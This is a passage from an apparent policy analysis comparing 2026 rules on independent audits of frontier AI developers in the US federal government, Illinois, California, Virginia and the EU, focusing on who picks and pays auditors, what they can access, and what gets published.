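The accord has no legal force, though it mentions the possibility of later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some dates in early December. By December 31, 2026, they are to hire an outside auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to set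 minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for completing the audits. An auditor hired in December will start work before the company's minimum standards are in place, so it may have little to audit against at first.

### Illinois

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first US state law on frontier AI to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not require one. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits become compulsory on January 1, 2028.

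The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It would not cover an insurer that merely uses AI to decide claims. These terms come from the engrossed text, a version from before the governor signed the act.

The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The fee can't depend on the findings, a condition the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard also sets. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of these models. These terms don't stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked.

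The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may make the auditor read the materials on site, restrict note-taking and copying, and forbid the auditor to keep them. A ban on keeping materials is understandable for model weights, but it would make later supervision difficult, because an inspector could not review working papers that the auditor was not allowed to keep.

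The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can ask for access to the report, but that version may be redacted too. The developer makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those reasons allow.

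The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks, and also assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer writes its own framework, which must explain, among other things, how it defines dangerous levels of ability and how it responds to them. A developer could therefore set a high threshold for danger, follow its own policy and receive a clean report. Other audits of company controls have the same weakness, though the public can at least read the framework and criticise it.

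Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, according to Latham & Watkins. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers, so damage to the company's reputation will probably matter more.

### California, Virginia and a federal draft

California and Virginia have started with the auditors instead. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on several of them, summarises three measures that the two states enacted in 2026:

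- California's **SB 813** asks a state agency to bring together working groups, which will set standards and procedures for verification organisations.
- California's **AB 1405** creates a state register of AI auditors. Nobody outside the register may offer or carry out an AI audit.
- Virginia's **HB 797** tells a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law. Legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

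By this account, the measures settle who may audit, or how the state might decide that, but not which companies need an audit or who pays for it. The details of access, records and publication will depend on the standards and on later laws. If California's register defined an audit broadly, a university group might need to register before testing a chatbot without the company's help, although the group's independence is the main reason to trust it.

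The federal draft would require more of auditors than Illinois does. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan (2026) dated June 2, proposes audits by licensed verification organisations. The auditors would check whether a developer complied with the act and would also judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the audit reports.

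Under the draft, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about whether possible cures for disease outweigh a small chance of more than 50 deaths. A company that could choose its auditor would naturally prefer the more optimistic one. Independent assignment is therefore much more important if auditors make such judgements than if they only check signatures and dates.

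The draft also has a section on moving the regulation of AI model development from the states to the federal government. It is a discussion draft with no legal effect, but if Congress passed a version that overrode state laws, Illinois's audits might end before the first one was due.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for particular uses of AI and for general-purpose models. It classes AI that prices life and health insurance as high-risk, for example, but lets the provider assess its own system's compliance. An outside body has to assess some biometric systems, such as certain kinds of face recognition, and the provider chooses and pays that body.

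The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can skip the independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. A shortage of evaluators could therefore excuse a company from independent evaluation.

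The company picks the evaluators and normally pays them. It sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, including any reports from outside evaluators, and keeps its records for at least ten years. The public gets summaries when they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

The act also gives the European Commission powers that don't depend on the company's choice of auditor. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

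| Rule | Who picks and pays? | What can the auditor see? | Who keeps the records? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer or vendor | Data that they supply | Mainly the employer or vendor | A summary of selection rates and impact ratios |
| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | Not specified | No publication required |
| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed text) | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The developer | A summary and a redacted report |
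| EU Code of Practice | The developer | "Appropriate" access | The developer, with a report to the AI Office | Summaries where necessary |
| European Commission's own evaluation | The Commission | The model through an interface, or its source code | The Commission and the developer | At the Commission's discretion, within confidentiality rules |

Under the first four, the company chooses and pays the auditor, much as in the old system in Gujarat. The Commission's power is closer to the new system there, but the Commission will probably use it on only a few models. The European think tank interface wants the AI Office to accredit and oversee evaluators, and public grants and competitions to increase their number. Grants would make evaluators less dependent on the companies, and accreditation would make it harder for a company to claim that it could find no suitable evaluator. The company would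 still choose its evaluator under both measures.
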